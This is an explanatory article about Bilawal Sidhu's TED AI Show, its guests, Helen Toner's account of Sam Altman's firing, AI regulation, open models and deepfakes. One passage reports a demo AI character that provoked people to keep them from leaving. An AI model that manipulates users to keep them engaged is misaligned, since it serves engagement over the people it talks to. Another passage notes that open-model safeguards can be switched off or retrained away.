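# Bilawal Sidhu and The TED AI Show: Conversations on AI Risk and Policy

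## Who is Bilawal Sidhu, and what was The TED AI Show?

Bilawal Sidhu is a video creator and former Google product manager who hosted The TED AI Show, a weekly podcast about artificial intelligence, from May 2024 to January 2025. TED, a non-profit that runs conferences and publishes talks, made the show for a general audience. The second episode became international news. In it, Helen Toner, a former director of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explained why the board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Other guests discussed elections, hiring software, national security and the United Nations' plans for governing AI. Sidhu has since picked technology speakers for TED, and in 2026 he built WorldView, a surveillance demonstration.

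Arguments about AI risk in those months were of roughly two kinds. Some concerned harm from systems already in use, such as deepfakes (audio, images or video made or altered by AI that pass for recordings of real people or events). Others concerned systems that nobody had yet built. OpenAI's stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some researchers expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and think this poses an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Judging by its episode list, the show spent much more time on present harms than on existential risk.

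### Career and business ties

Sidhu came to AI through computer graphics, which he took up at 11. He grew up in India, Britain and the United States, studied computer science and business at the University of Southern California, and worked as a consultant at Deloitte before joining Google in 2017. The fullest account of his career is Stackforce's *Bilawal Sidhu*, a professional profile from May 2026, written partly in the first person. TED says he spent six years at Google as a product manager. The profile's dates support the six years (he left on 28 March 2023), but he spent the first year producing virtual-reality videos.

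His later jobs at Google were mostly about maps. From 2019 to 2021 he was product lead for photogrammetry, which means building 3D models from photographs, and worked with more than 60 engineers on a 3D copy of the world. He then worked on Immersive View, which lets people look around a realistic model of a place in Google Maps, and on a tool developers can use to anchor digital objects to real locations. Sidhu usually calls this wider field spatial intelligence, meaning AI that understands places, objects and movement in the physical world.

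Sidhu began making videos as a sideline and went full-time after his short clips had drawn millions of views, according to Jim O’Shaughnessy, who interviewed him for the podcast Infinite Loops in July 2024. Many of the videos are realistic footage of things that never happened. When a rumour about aliens at a Miami shopping mall spread on social media, Sidhu made a clip of giant shadowy figures invading the mall, which drew 11 million views on TikTok in 24 hours. He told O’Shaughnessy that the clip took a couple of hours on a weekend, when it would once have taken him about a week, and that some viewers believed it. He already had experience making such footage when he covered deepfakes in the first episode of his own podcast.

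Figures for his audience vary by date and by which platforms they count. Neville Medhora's *Interviewing Bilawal Sidhu* (2024) gave 1.4 million subscribers on YouTube and TikTok in December 2024, near the end of the show's run. Sidhu's profile put the total at more than 1.6 million in May 2026, and AWE's *Bilawal Sidhu*, a speaker biography for an augmented-reality conference, gave the same number that August. The rise may be smaller than it looks, because the profile's total includes other platforms, and YouTube and TikTok still account for only about 1.4 million of it.

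Sidhu first appeared at TED as a speaker. In a 2023 talk, he demonstrated AI tools for artists, including 3D scans that, according to TED, "let you redesign the physical world in real time". He says he began working for TED as a curator and host that December.

Two months later, in February 2024, he became a scout for Andreessen Horowitz, a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm known as a16z. A scout looks for young companies that a venture firm might back, and often invests small sums on its behalf. Sidhu lists his scout investments together with those he makes with his own money as an angel investor, so it is unclear whose money went into which company. The list includes Pika, which makes AI video tools, and Convai, which makes software for talking characters in video games. Intro's *Bilawal Sidhu*, the page where he sells advice by video call at $500 for 15 minutes, also mentions Convai.

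Convai's chief executive, Purnendu Mukherjee, was a guest on the show in June 2024, four months after Sidhu began scouting. In the transcript of The TED AI Show's *Your next best friend may be 100% AI w/ Purnendu Mukherjee* (2024), neither man mentions an investment. Sidhu gives no date for his investment in either profile, so he may have made it after the interview. He also lists the chip company NVIDIA as a consulting client, again without a date, and NVIDIA managers appeared in two episodes. He was open about his work for Google, his former employer. Before interviewing Brian McClendon, who had led the Google Maps teams, Sidhu told listeners that he had spent years on Google's 3D maps and that McClendon had laid the foundations for them.

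Sidhu earned part of his living advising technology companies while he covered the industry, and he had a financial interest in start-ups of the kind he interviewed. None of this is evidence that he went easy on a guest.

### How the show worked

The trailer came out on 16 April 2024 and the first full episode on 21 May. Episodes ran from 27 minutes to a little over an hour. Sidhu opened with a stock promise that the show would work out how people can "live and thrive" while AI transforms the world. TED produced the series with Cosmic Standard. The credits include producers, editors, a showrunner and a fact-checker, so Sidhu probably did not choose the guests and questions alone.

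Episodes usually had a monologue, an interview and closing reflections, and the Convai episode follows this pattern closely. Sidhu begins in the role of Master Chief, the soldier-hero of the video game Halo, then remembers playing it at 11 in his family's living room and growing attached to Cortana, the hero's AI companion. He explains how such characters have changed since they could only recite a script, and asks what people might gain or lose by befriending them. The conversation with Mukherjee takes up most of the half hour. Afterwards, Sidhu describes a visit to Convai's headquarters, where he chatted with an anime character on a large screen and tried to push it off its corporate script, but it gave canned replies. He ends by doubting whether such characters will ever reach the "messier more human parts" of how people relate to one another.

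That doubt comes after the interview, when Mukherjee could not answer it. To know what Sidhu himself thought, a reader needs the monologues and endings as well as the questions. His questions often restate the guest's last point in a friendly way, and his agreement during a conversation may only be politeness.

The show's audience size is hard to establish. Sidhu claims that it had more than 1.1 million downloads within its first eight episodes and ranked among the world's top 15 technology podcasts. No comparable figure exists for the later episodes. The first eight included the Toner interview, which "made headlines around the world", according to *Blending reality & imagination using art + science* on the visual-effects site fxguide.

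The show's last episode, *How Pokemon Go and augmented reality are transforming how we’ll navigate the world*, came out on 21 January 2025. In it, Sidhu said there had been 25 episodes, which he called season one, and announced that he was becoming a guest curator, bringing technology speakers to TED's stage. In the episode notes, TED promised news about a second season, but none had appeared by October 2026.

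The podcast's feed, the list of recordings that subscribers receive, includes more than the show's own episodes. In October 2026 it held 37 items, according to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The TED AI Show*. One is the trailer, and 11 are episodes of other podcasts that TED republished. Six of those filled a summer break in July and August 2024, and Sidhu is the guest in two of them. Three more ran after he had stopped hosting: one from Vox and one from a16z's cryptocurrency podcast, both in April 2025, and one about data centres from TED Tech in July 2026. Sidhu scouts for a16z, but the firm's episode ran 12 weeks after his last one as host.

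### Who the guests were

TED advertised conversations with "leading experts, artists, journalists, and more". The largest group of guests was company founders and executives, whom that list doesn't name. They were the only guests on 12 of the 25 episodes.

| Kind of guest | Episodes | Guests and subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, policy experts and critics | 8 | Sam Gregory (deepfakes), Helen Toner (OpenAI and regulation), Patrick Lin (bias), Gary Marcus (hype), Nita Farahany (privacy of thought), Ian Bremmer (the UN's plan), Kathleen Fisher (national security), Anil Seth (consciousness) |
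| Journalists | 2 | Vittoria Elliott (elections), Hilke Schellmann (hiring) |
| Founders and executives | 12 | Purnendu Mukherjee (Convai), Alison Darcy (Woebot, with a user of its therapy app), Thomas Dohmke (GitHub), Sal Khan (Khan Academy), Scott Mann (Flawless), Aravind Srinivas (Perplexity), Ragavan Srinivasan (Meta), Thomas Wolf (Hugging Face), Justin Maier and Maxfield Hulker (Civitai), Rev Lebaredian (NVIDIA), Victor Riparbelli (Synthesia), Brian McClendon (Niantic) |
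| Artists | 1 | Claire Silver |
| A company manager with a scientist | 1 | Dion Harris (NVIDIA) and the climate physicist Tapio Schneider |
| No outside guest | 1 | Sidhu and a producer try out ChatGPT's voice mode |

A few of these placements are debatable. Khan founded a non-profit, but he came on to talk about its new chatbot. Fisher runs an office at DARPA, the American military's research agency, and so funds AI as well as studying it. About half the episodes feature someone who builds or sells the technology under discussion, and moving either guest would not change that share much.

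Ten episodes deal mainly with harm, policy or the limits of AI, and they are the only ten whose guests were researchers, policy experts, critics or journalists. When the guest was a founder or executive, risk was usually a secondary subject, after the product. For example, according to TED's summary, the Synthesia episode covers the dangers of selling lifelike video avatars to the public and the company's rules against abuse, but the guest describing those dangers was also selling the avatars.

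The same difficulty affects Sidhu's three episodes on open models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The episodes ran between 15 October and 19 November 2024, with guests from Meta, Hugging Face and Civitai, all of which release such models or host them for others. No guest in those five weeks came on to argue that powerful models should stay closed.

The guests also shifted towards founders and executives during the run, from four of the first 13 episodes to eight of the last 12. In the early months, episodes centred on harm, policy or limits included those with Gregory, Toner, Lin and Marcus, all released within eight weeks. Episodes with Farahany, Elliott and Bremmer followed within ten days in September 2024. From October on, the only episodes centred on these subjects were those with Schellmann, Fisher and Seth. Nobody involved has explained whether TED planned the change or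 simply took the guests it could get.

Nobody on the list was chiefly an alignment researcher, someone who works on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Nor was anyone chiefly an advocate of the view that AI could wipe out humanity, though the subject could still come up in conversation. Toner came closest, as a policy specialist who had sat on the board of a company trying to build AGI. Marcus was there as a sceptic of the hype around current systems, and Seth to discuss whether machines could be conscious.

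"The magic intelligence in the sky", an episode shared from Vox, is the only item in the feed directly about catastrophic risk. Part of a miniseries by Julia Longoria, it covers a thinker who raised the alarm about AI before most people had heard of it, and why technology billionaires worry about paper clips. That worry refers to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips turns everything within reach, including people, into raw material. TED put the episode in the feed on 11 April 2025, eleven weeks after Sidhu's last show.

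## What did Helen Toner tell Sidhu about OpenAI and about regulating AI?

Helen Toner told Sidhu that OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023 because they could no longer believe what he told them. She also argued that governments should regulate AI, though less strictly than Sidhu had expected. Toner works on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and was one of the directors who voted to remove Altman. Her interview, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, came out on The TED AI Show on 28 May 2024. She spends about eight of its 40 minutes on the firing and most of the rest on policy.

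Sidhu linked the two subjects by contrasting oversight by a company's own directors with government regulation. In his introduction, he said the OpenAI affair showed that trusting technology companies to govern themselves may not always end well.

### Why the board fired Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in 2023 a non-profit board still controlled its business. According to Toner, the board existed to put the public good ahead of profits and investors. On Friday 17 November it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". By Monday Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had announced that it was hiring him, and most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to follow. OpenAI took him back within five days. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

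Toner could say little at the time because the law firm WilmerHale was investigating the affair for OpenAI. On the podcast she accused Altman of withholding information for years, misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes lying outright. Some of her examples can now be compared with sworn testimony that several of the people involved gave in spring 2026 in Musk v. Altman. In that lawsuit, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning the non-profit mission.

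Her best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said. She cannot have meant every director, since Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were both directors and company leaders. But Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, supported her account in court. Zilis testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about a launch on that scale without any word to the directors, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Zilis has children with Musk and testified for his side, so she was not a neutral witness. Toner repeated her claim under oath and added that by then she was used to the board knowing little.

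She also complained that Altman had never told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, even as he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that Altman testified he never received money from the fund and had held the controlling position temporarily, for tax reasons. If so, he did not profit from the fund, but Toner's complaint was that the board did not know he owned it.

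As her next example, Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it impossible to know how well they worked. She did not describe any specific occasion. The closest support comes from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the company's deployment safety board, as Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. Because Altman said this to Murati rather than to the board, her testimony makes Toner's claim more plausible but does not confirm it.

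The fourth example concerned Toner herself. In autumn 2023 she had co-written a research paper for policymakers that seemed to criticise OpenAI and favour its competitor Anthropic. It came out while the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection regulator, was investigating OpenAI. Toner told Sidhu that the paper's contents had nothing to do with the firing. The problem, she said, was that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board in late October, when they were already talking seriously about dismissing him. Tasha McCauley, another of the four, was more specific at the trial. According to the article *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said Altman had lied to a fellow director about whether McCauley intended to remove Toner. McCauley knew her own intentions, but she presumably learned what Altman had said from the other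 director.

Toner gave the most weight to her last reason. That October, she said, two executives told the board that they could not trust Altman, that he had created a toxic atmosphere and that he was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI. They used the phrase "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots and documents. Toner did not name them, but the trial evidence leaves little doubt that they were Sutskever and Murati. The Verge (2026) reported that Murati gave screenshots and other material to Sutskever, who made his case to the directors in a 52-page memo.

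The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* adds two facts that listeners could not have learned from the podcast. Sutskever was both one of the complainants and one of the four directors who voted. Also, either D'Angelo or the three independent directors together (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner) had asked him to collect the screenshots, so the board was by then helping to gather the evidence as well as judging it.

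This is still the best-supported part of Toner's account. She told Sidhu that Sutskever and Murati had since played down their complaints, yet under oath they largely repeated them. Sutskever confirmed that when he wrote the memo, he believed its opening charge that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Both had grievances of their own. Murati said Altman had undermined her at work, and he had reportedly reduced Sutskever's role that October.

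Altman disputes the central charge, that he lied to the board. Testifying in Musk's lawsuit, he refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to the Piedmont Exedra. The court was not asked to decide whether he had lied. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

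### Why the staff wanted him back

Sidhu asked why nearly everyone at OpenAI wanted Altman back if he was so hard to trust. Toner replied that the staff had heard that either Altman would return at once, with a new board of his choosing and no accountability, or the company would be destroyed. She said this was never true, but she understood why people went along. Some were about to make a lot of money from a planned sale of employees' shares, while others loved their teams or feared for their jobs.

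Toner thought the press had paid too little attention to employees' fear of Altman. She said some had seen him retaliate against critics and worried that he would make their lives miserable if they opposed him and he won.

Toner also cited reports about Altman's earlier career. According to these, the start-up investor Y Combinator had fired him, and managers at his first company, Loopt, had twice asked its board to fire him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, publicly denied the first report within days of the episode, and said the firm had only asked Altman to choose between it and OpenAI. This history is more relevant to Altman's character than to the staff's motives, since many employees may not have known it.

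Toner said much less about the board's own conduct. She said the directors had told almost no one except their lawyers beforehand because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. They may have been right, but their secrecy meant that the staff lost their chief executive overnight without learning why. Murati had supplied some of the evidence against Altman but still wanted him back. Robertson and colleagues reported her testimony that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and that the board had been neither transparent nor trustworthy in its process. Altman testified that the directors would not explain the charge even to him.

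### OpenAI's reply

Sidhu's team sent Altman a transcript a few hours before finishing the episode. Bret Taylor, who had become chair of OpenAI's board after the firing, replied, and Sidhu read his full reply at the end. Taylor was "disappointed" that Toner kept returning to the subject. He said WilmerHale had concluded that the old board did not act out of concern about the safety and security of OpenAI's products, how fast the company was developing them, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. He added that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return and the old board's resignation.

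Taylor's statement rebuts a popular theory that the directors fired Altman because some dangerous advance in the technology had frightened them. Toner had instead accused Altman of misleading the board, and Taylor's list does not include statements to the board. The two accounts come closest to conflicting over the safety processes, but even there her complaint was that Altman's information was wrong, not that a particular product was unsafe. Taylor did not deny any of her examples.

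He also left out the parts of the review that fit her account. In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the firing to a "loss of trust" between the board and Altman. It also found that the board's original announcement about candour had accurately stated its reasons. Taylor had told reporters that March that the old board acted in good faith, according to WABE's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

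Other findings favour Altman. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted in haste, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. It concluded that they had the right to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, which does not say whether Altman misled the board.

The 95% figure shows how much support Altman had, which Toner never disputed. It is poor evidence about his honesty, since even Sutskever, who had just written 52 pages accusing Altman of lying, signed the staff letter calling for his return.

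Most of the press coverage was about Altman's firing. Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024) called the interview Toner's "fullest account to date". Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* also put the Twitter remark in its headline, and noted that Toner and McCauley had criticised OpenAI's governance in The Economist two days earlier. Fortune (2024) wrote that the directors had looked like "clumsy amateurs" in November, but that after the interview it was Altman's reputation that was suffering. Toner tried to redirect attention to AI policy, pointing out in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced in a separate article that most of the episode was about it.

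### Toner's case for regulation

Sidhu opened the policy half by asking what concrete risks people had to worry about. Toner started with ordinary software, saying that if a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, or a state uses it to decide who gets parole, the system has to work well and people need a way to challenge the result. She saw no need for rules about how Spotify picks songs. Looking further ahead, she worried about AI that would give any amateur hacker the skills of an intelligence agency.

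Much of the law Toner wanted already existed. It is illegal to discriminate by race or sex whether or not a computer makes the decision, the Department of Transportation already handles self-driving cars, and banking regulators have rules that cover AI in banks. She thought these agencies mostly needed more staff and sometimes slightly wider powers. The open question was whether the most advanced systems, which can do things no computer had done before, needed their own rules to make companies develop and release them responsibly.

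Toner preferred adaptation to legislation for some harms. When Sidhu described scammers who clone a relative's voice and stage a fake kidnapping, she advised listeners to warn their parents and stop using voice recognition for their bank accounts. She expected most people would know the trick within five years and few would still fall for it.

Her answer on facial recognition was stricter. Sidhu brought up Madison Square Garden, the New York arena, which had used the technology to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing its owner. Toner observed that a neighbour could always have seen someone misbehave and told the police. Cameras made that easier, and AI that watches every camera all the time makes it cheap and universal. The act is still the same, but doing it at that scale changes its effects. She described how police had jailed a woman, eight months pregnant, based only on a false match.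 Even so, she opposed a total ban on police use, and wanted to know what happens when the system is wrong and what recourse people have. She thought the law should be tighter on private companies.

Sidhu then asked how a café in a viral video could legally time its customers and count the drinks each barista made. Toner blamed the lack of a federal privacy law. She must have meant a general one, since narrower laws cover areas such as medical records. She mentioned a new attempt in Congress to pass one, which people thought might succeed. This was probably the American Privacy Rights Act, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

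Toner said AI is hard to regulate because the term covers many technologies and uses, and because what they can do changes faster than governments make policy. She thought the hardest problem was that experts disagree, often with great confidence, about where AI is going, so policymakers cannot tell whom to believe. She knew of no regulation that had got it completely right.

Because of that uncertainty, she most favored policies that would help people learn more about AI. She praised a requirement in President Biden's October 2023 executive order that companies training especially advanced models report certain information to the government. It did not ban any model or require anyone's approval. She also wanted public money for research on measuring AI, since researchers were still bad at telling how capable a system was or how two systems compared.

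On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that required the reports, before the Commerce Department had finished the regulation that would have made them routine. That September, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Commerce Department continued the kind of measurement work Toner had hoped for. It kept its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

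Governments depend on companies for most of what they know about advanced models, just as OpenAI's directors depended on Altman for most of what they knew about the company. Neither speaker drew this connection to the first half of the interview. A legal duty to report would not guarantee honest reports, but it would give the government a less drastic remedy for false ones than the board's, which was to fire the chief executive.

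Sidhu raised the problem of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to their own benefit. He said large AI companies might refuse to reveal how their models work, or might welcome rules that keep out future competitors. Toner thought some company influence was unavoidable, because a typical Senate staffer might cover technology along with trade, agriculture, education and veterans' affairs, and needs outside help. Policymakers can also do real damage if they never talk to the companies they regulate. She proposed funding independent organisations that could point out when a company was serving itself, so that policymakers would hear from companies but not almost exclusively from them. Her employer, CSET, is one such organisation, so she was partly arguing for her own field.

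It seemed to Sidhu that the law could do little about open models short of watching every computer. Toner saw options between doing nothing and going that far. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, had removed some that it considered offensive or dangerous, and she said this had meaningfully reduced their use. Social media platforms could limit the spread of harmful material even if nobody could prevent its creation, and records of where an image came from might help people recognise fakes. She did not expect any of these measures to work perfectly. Removing a model from one site does not remove the copies that people already have.

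When Sidhu asked Toner to describe a dystopia, she began with one close to the present, in which automated systems make important decisions badly and people have no way to question them. She also found a future like the one in the film WALL-E especially plausible. In the film, people spend their days in moving chairs while machines supply food and entertainment. She said that companies have a natural incentive to sell what people want in the moment, which may differ from what makes a life meaningful, and that without any dramatic event, people might hand over more and more decisions to computers that have no concept of joy or beauty.

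This comes close to one form of existential risk, a permanent loss of human control, but it could happen without a hostile machine. Toner's policies also do the least about this danger. Reporting rules and discrimination law would not stop people from choosing to give up control a little at a time, and she suggested nothing that would. Sidhu responded to the point about entertainment by comparing it to junk food, then moved on to utopia without asking who would make the decisions.

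### How Sidhu's view of Toner changed

News coverage in 2023 had led Sidhu to think of Toner as a pessimist standing in the way of progress, or even a "maniacal power seeker" who used safety as a weapon. He began to reconsider at TED's conference in Vancouver in April 2024, where she briefly told him her story. He still went into the interview expecting someone who believed that more laws were always better. In his closing remarks, he said he had been wrong, because she saw a place for rules, optimism about technology, and letting society adapt.

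Sidhu accepted Toner's account of OpenAI more readily than the evidence then justified. The episode's title includes the phrase "what really went down", and he says in his introduction that Toner reveals it. He asked her two open questions about Altman's firing and return, did not press her on any example, and then used the affair to argue for regulation. He read Taylor's statement without comment, and Toner had no chance to answer it on air.

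Sidhu himself concluded that policy could check bad economic incentives without being heavy-handed or hobbling innovation. He thought people in technology know the subject best but have a profit motive, while the officials who write the rules often lack expertise. He understood why many in the industry distrust regulators, citing India, which had recently told companies to get approval before releasing any AI model and then backed down after an outcry. But he saw that as a reason for technologists to talk to governments more, because staying away would only produce more bad laws.

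## What did the show's other guests say about AI's risks, and how did Sidhu question them?

The other guests mostly warned about existing dangers, such as fake recordings, biased software and a few companies controlling a powerful technology. Sidhu often raised the main objection himself, but when a guest's answer didn't address it, he tended to agree and move on. He did this most clearly in his interviews with executives of Meta and Convai.

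### Meta's case for open models

Ragavan Srinivasan, a vice president of product at Meta, led the team behind Llama, then the best-known family of open models. In The TED AI Show's *How Meta wants to shape our digital future with open source AI* (15 October 2024), he argued that giving Llama away was good for both developers and Meta.

A business that uses a closed model sends its questions to the owner's computers and gets answers back. With Llama, it gets the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so it can run the model on its own machines and change it. Srinivasan gave the example of a drug company that wants to train a model further on confidential research. He also described a developer who had connected Llama to the messages on a laptop and could ask questions about them on a plane, without any data leaving the laptop.

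Srinivasan said the policy "isn't only altruistic". Outsiders made Llama run more efficiently and wrote software to connect it to other systems, and Meta could use their work. He also expected open systems to win in the end, as he said open web browsers had, and Meta wanted to influence how those systems developed.

Sidhu brought up the common complaint that Llama is not really open source because Meta releases only the weights. Srinivasan replied that people had devised the term for software, while a model also involves data and weights. He expected a new definition to emerge, as Creative Commons licences had adapted the idea to writing and pictures. He did not mention that Meta had not released the training data, or that its licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. Thirteen days later the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition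 of open-source software, published a definition for AI that Llama did not meet.

Sidhu then asked whether openness was partly a way to stay ahead of regulators, since nobody is in charge of a model once it is public. Srinivasan said it was closer to the opposite, because governments that wanted their own national model came to Meta, which could then educate policymakers about why the technology should stay open. This answer did not explain how a government could supervise thousands of people running altered copies of Llama. Sidhu did not pursue the point, although the executive was describing something close to regulatory capture, which Sidhu had discussed with Toner less than five months earlier.

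Sidhu then asked how Meta prevents misuse. Srinivasan said that Meta builds some protection into the model but not too much, because a tutoring app and a dating app for students need different limits. It therefore supplies Llama Guard, a set of filters that check the model's inputs and outputs, and each developer decides how strict to make them. Sidhu said this made "a ton of sense".

The filters help a developer who wants a safe product, but someone who wants help with a crime can leave them off. That person can also retrain the model to weaken its built-in protections, using the same access to the weights that Srinivasan had recommended to drug companies. Sidhu had said in his introduction that not everyone would use open technology for the public's good, but neither he nor Srinivasan returned to what Meta could do about such a person.

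According to a summary by This Week in Startups, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, favours limiting access to harmful materials and their precursors over regulating open models. That might stop someone from making a biological weapon, which requires physical ingredients, but it would do little against hacking. CyberScoop (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in attacks using AI since September, some of them with cheap open models. Other attackers used illicitly resold access to AI models, so closing every model would not have solved the problem either.

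Sidhu's bluntest question was why anyone should trust Meta with the future of AI, given the accusations that it had influenced elections, misused personal data and spread misinformation. Srinivasan conceded that Meta had made mistakes and said openness should rebuild trust by letting people see how Meta builds Llama. But a model's weights alone do not show what data went into it. Sidhu had asked earlier whether Meta's huge audience gave it a special supply of data for future models. Srinivasan said users' feedback mainly improved particular products and went back into the core models "not as much as you might imagine". Sidhu did not ask how much feedback went into the core models, or whether users could refuse to let Meta use theirs.

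Srinivasan said that Meta wanted to reach AGI and that Llama would stay open. Together, these aims would put AGI in the hands of anyone with enough computing power, and Meta could not take it back. This was the largest risk in the conversation, but Sidhu never asked whether some abilities would be too dangerous to release. Zuckerberg partly answered that question in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, without its weights.

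In his closing remarks, Sidhu called Meta's openness refreshing. He said people should always hold the company accountable, but that its move suggested "a commitment to the public good". This was more generous than Srinivasan's explanation, which gave the advantage to Meta as a major reason. IBM, which had founded an alliance with Meta in December 2023 to promote open AI, sponsored the episode, although the advertisement Sidhu read was for IBM's consulting business.

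Thomas Wolf, the chief science officer of Hugging Face, came on two weeks later. In The TED AI Show's *How open-source AI will reshape power dynamics in tech* (2024), he discussed how open source can challenge the existing powers in AI. His company benefits as open models spread. Meta is an awkward example for this argument because it was already one of the most powerful technology companies and wanted more influence through Llama. But Srinivasan also said Llama had forced competitors to keep cutting their prices, which fits Wolf's view.

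Open models have since done well without depending on Meta. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in December 2026 that the best of them, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open model, from Amazon, was about six months behind.

### AI companions and private thoughts

Purnendu Mukherjee of Convai was also worried about a few companies having too much power, in his case over people's relationships. In The TED AI Show's *Your next best friend may be 100% AI* (2024), Sidhu asked what ethical problems arise as AI characters become more lifelike. Mukherjee imagined a child who grows up with an AI as teacher and mentor, and said no company should own a relationship like that. He wanted people to own their characters' memories through a blockchain, a shared record that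 no single company controls, and to protect the data with confidential computing, which keeps it hidden even during processing.

Sidhu made the danger more concrete by saying that such a character would hold years of a child's hopes and anxieties and draw conclusions from them. He agreed that decentralised AI might be the answer, and said that improving models without invading anyone's privacy sounded like "a tall order". He then turned to how soon players would have such companions, and did not ask whether Convai stored its own users' conversations the way Mukherjee recommended.

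Mukherjee also brought up a danger in his own product. At a demonstration, people had most enjoyed talking to the meanest character, which would say something provocative to draw them back when they tried to walk away. He compared this to how Facebook and TikTok had grown by showing people whatever stirred them up. He said Convai planned to balance engagement against what was good for people, but he did not explain how, and a company that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to favor engagement.

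When Sidhu asked whether it would matter if people in virtual worlds could no longer tell an AI from a human, Mukherjee quoted a line he remembered from a film, "If you cannot tell, does it matter?" According to TED's summary of neuroscientist Anil Seth's December 2024 episode, consciousness is what distinguishes brains from computers. A convincing conversation does not prove that an AI has this inner experience.

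The ethicist Nita Farahany warned that devices that sense brain activity could let employers and companies see or exploit what people are thinking. She wants the law to recognise a right to "cognitive liberty".

### Deepfakes and proof of what is real

Sam Gregory, a human rights activist and technologist, was Sidhu's first guest. Their episode, The TED AI Show's *Is AI destroying our sense of reality?* (2024), was released on 21 May and covered how people can protect their sense of what is real. In *When AI can fake reality, who can you trust?*, Gregory (2023) argued that once convincing deepfakes are common, people will dismiss things that really happened as well as believe fakes.

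In that talk he described a case he had seen, in which an Indian politician claimed that AI had faked leaked audio of the politician's voice. Experts built a model of the voice from almost an hour of genuine recordings and concluded that the leaked audio was at least partly real. Few newsrooms could do the same before an election, so a politician caught on tape can gain a lot of time by blaming AI.

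Content provenance, a verifiable record of where a piece of media came from and how it was edited, can make such disputes easier to settle. A camera or editing program attaches the record to the file, noting for example which device took a picture and whether AI altered it. It then adds a digital signature, a code calculated from the contents. If anyone changes the picture or the record without signing it again, the code no longer matches, and software can warn the viewer.

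The record is easy to lose. A screenshot does not include it, and many websites have removed such information from uploads. Most genuine footage has no record either, so a missing record does not prove that footage is fake. Even an intact record cannot rule out that the people on camera were acting. A record that names the person filming could also endanger someone who documents abuses by the police or the army.

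WITNESS, the organisation Gregory runs, rejects a simple division into AI and "not-AI" in a statement in its *News and Events*. That makes sense, since ordinary phones use AI to sharpen photographs and a single video may mix real footage with generated images. Gregory asks for "transparency, provenance and accountability through every stage of the AI pipeline", which would include the companies that make the models and the websites that spread the results.

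Viewers who saw Sidhu's original post of his alien video from Miami could have checked a provenance record and learned that he made the footage on a computer. The record would not have helped someone who received a copy from a friend.

Vittoria Elliott, who covered AI in elections for WIRED, discussed deepfakes with Sidhu that September, in a year when more than 50 countries voted. They also discussed AI bots that read thousands of documents to make policy decisions.

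### Whether AI is overhyped

Gary Marcus thought people were mistaking the skills of tools like ChatGPT for real intelligence. In the episode *Is AI just all hype?*, released on 9 July 2024, he warned that believing the hype might distract society from building the kind of AI it wants. According to TED, Sidhu looked for common ground between scepticism and optimism about technology.

Marcus had already argued that even such limited technology needs regulation. In *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, Marcus (2023) called for a global non-profit organisation to regulate AI because companies were putting untrustworthy systems into people's lives too quickly. The danger he described comes from systems that are widely used and often wrong, whether or not they become superintelligent.

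Two other guests discussed this kind of harm. The journalist Hilke Schellmann described how employers use AI to screen applicants and sometimes to decide whom to promote or fire, and where the software fails. The philosopher Patrick Lin discussed bias.

Marcus has also doubted AI's economic effect. In an interview for TWiT's *Debating AI's Future*, he said that despite early claims of huge productivity gains, GDP had "hardly moved at all". This is limited evidence against AI's economic effect, since businesses can take years to reorganise around a new technology.

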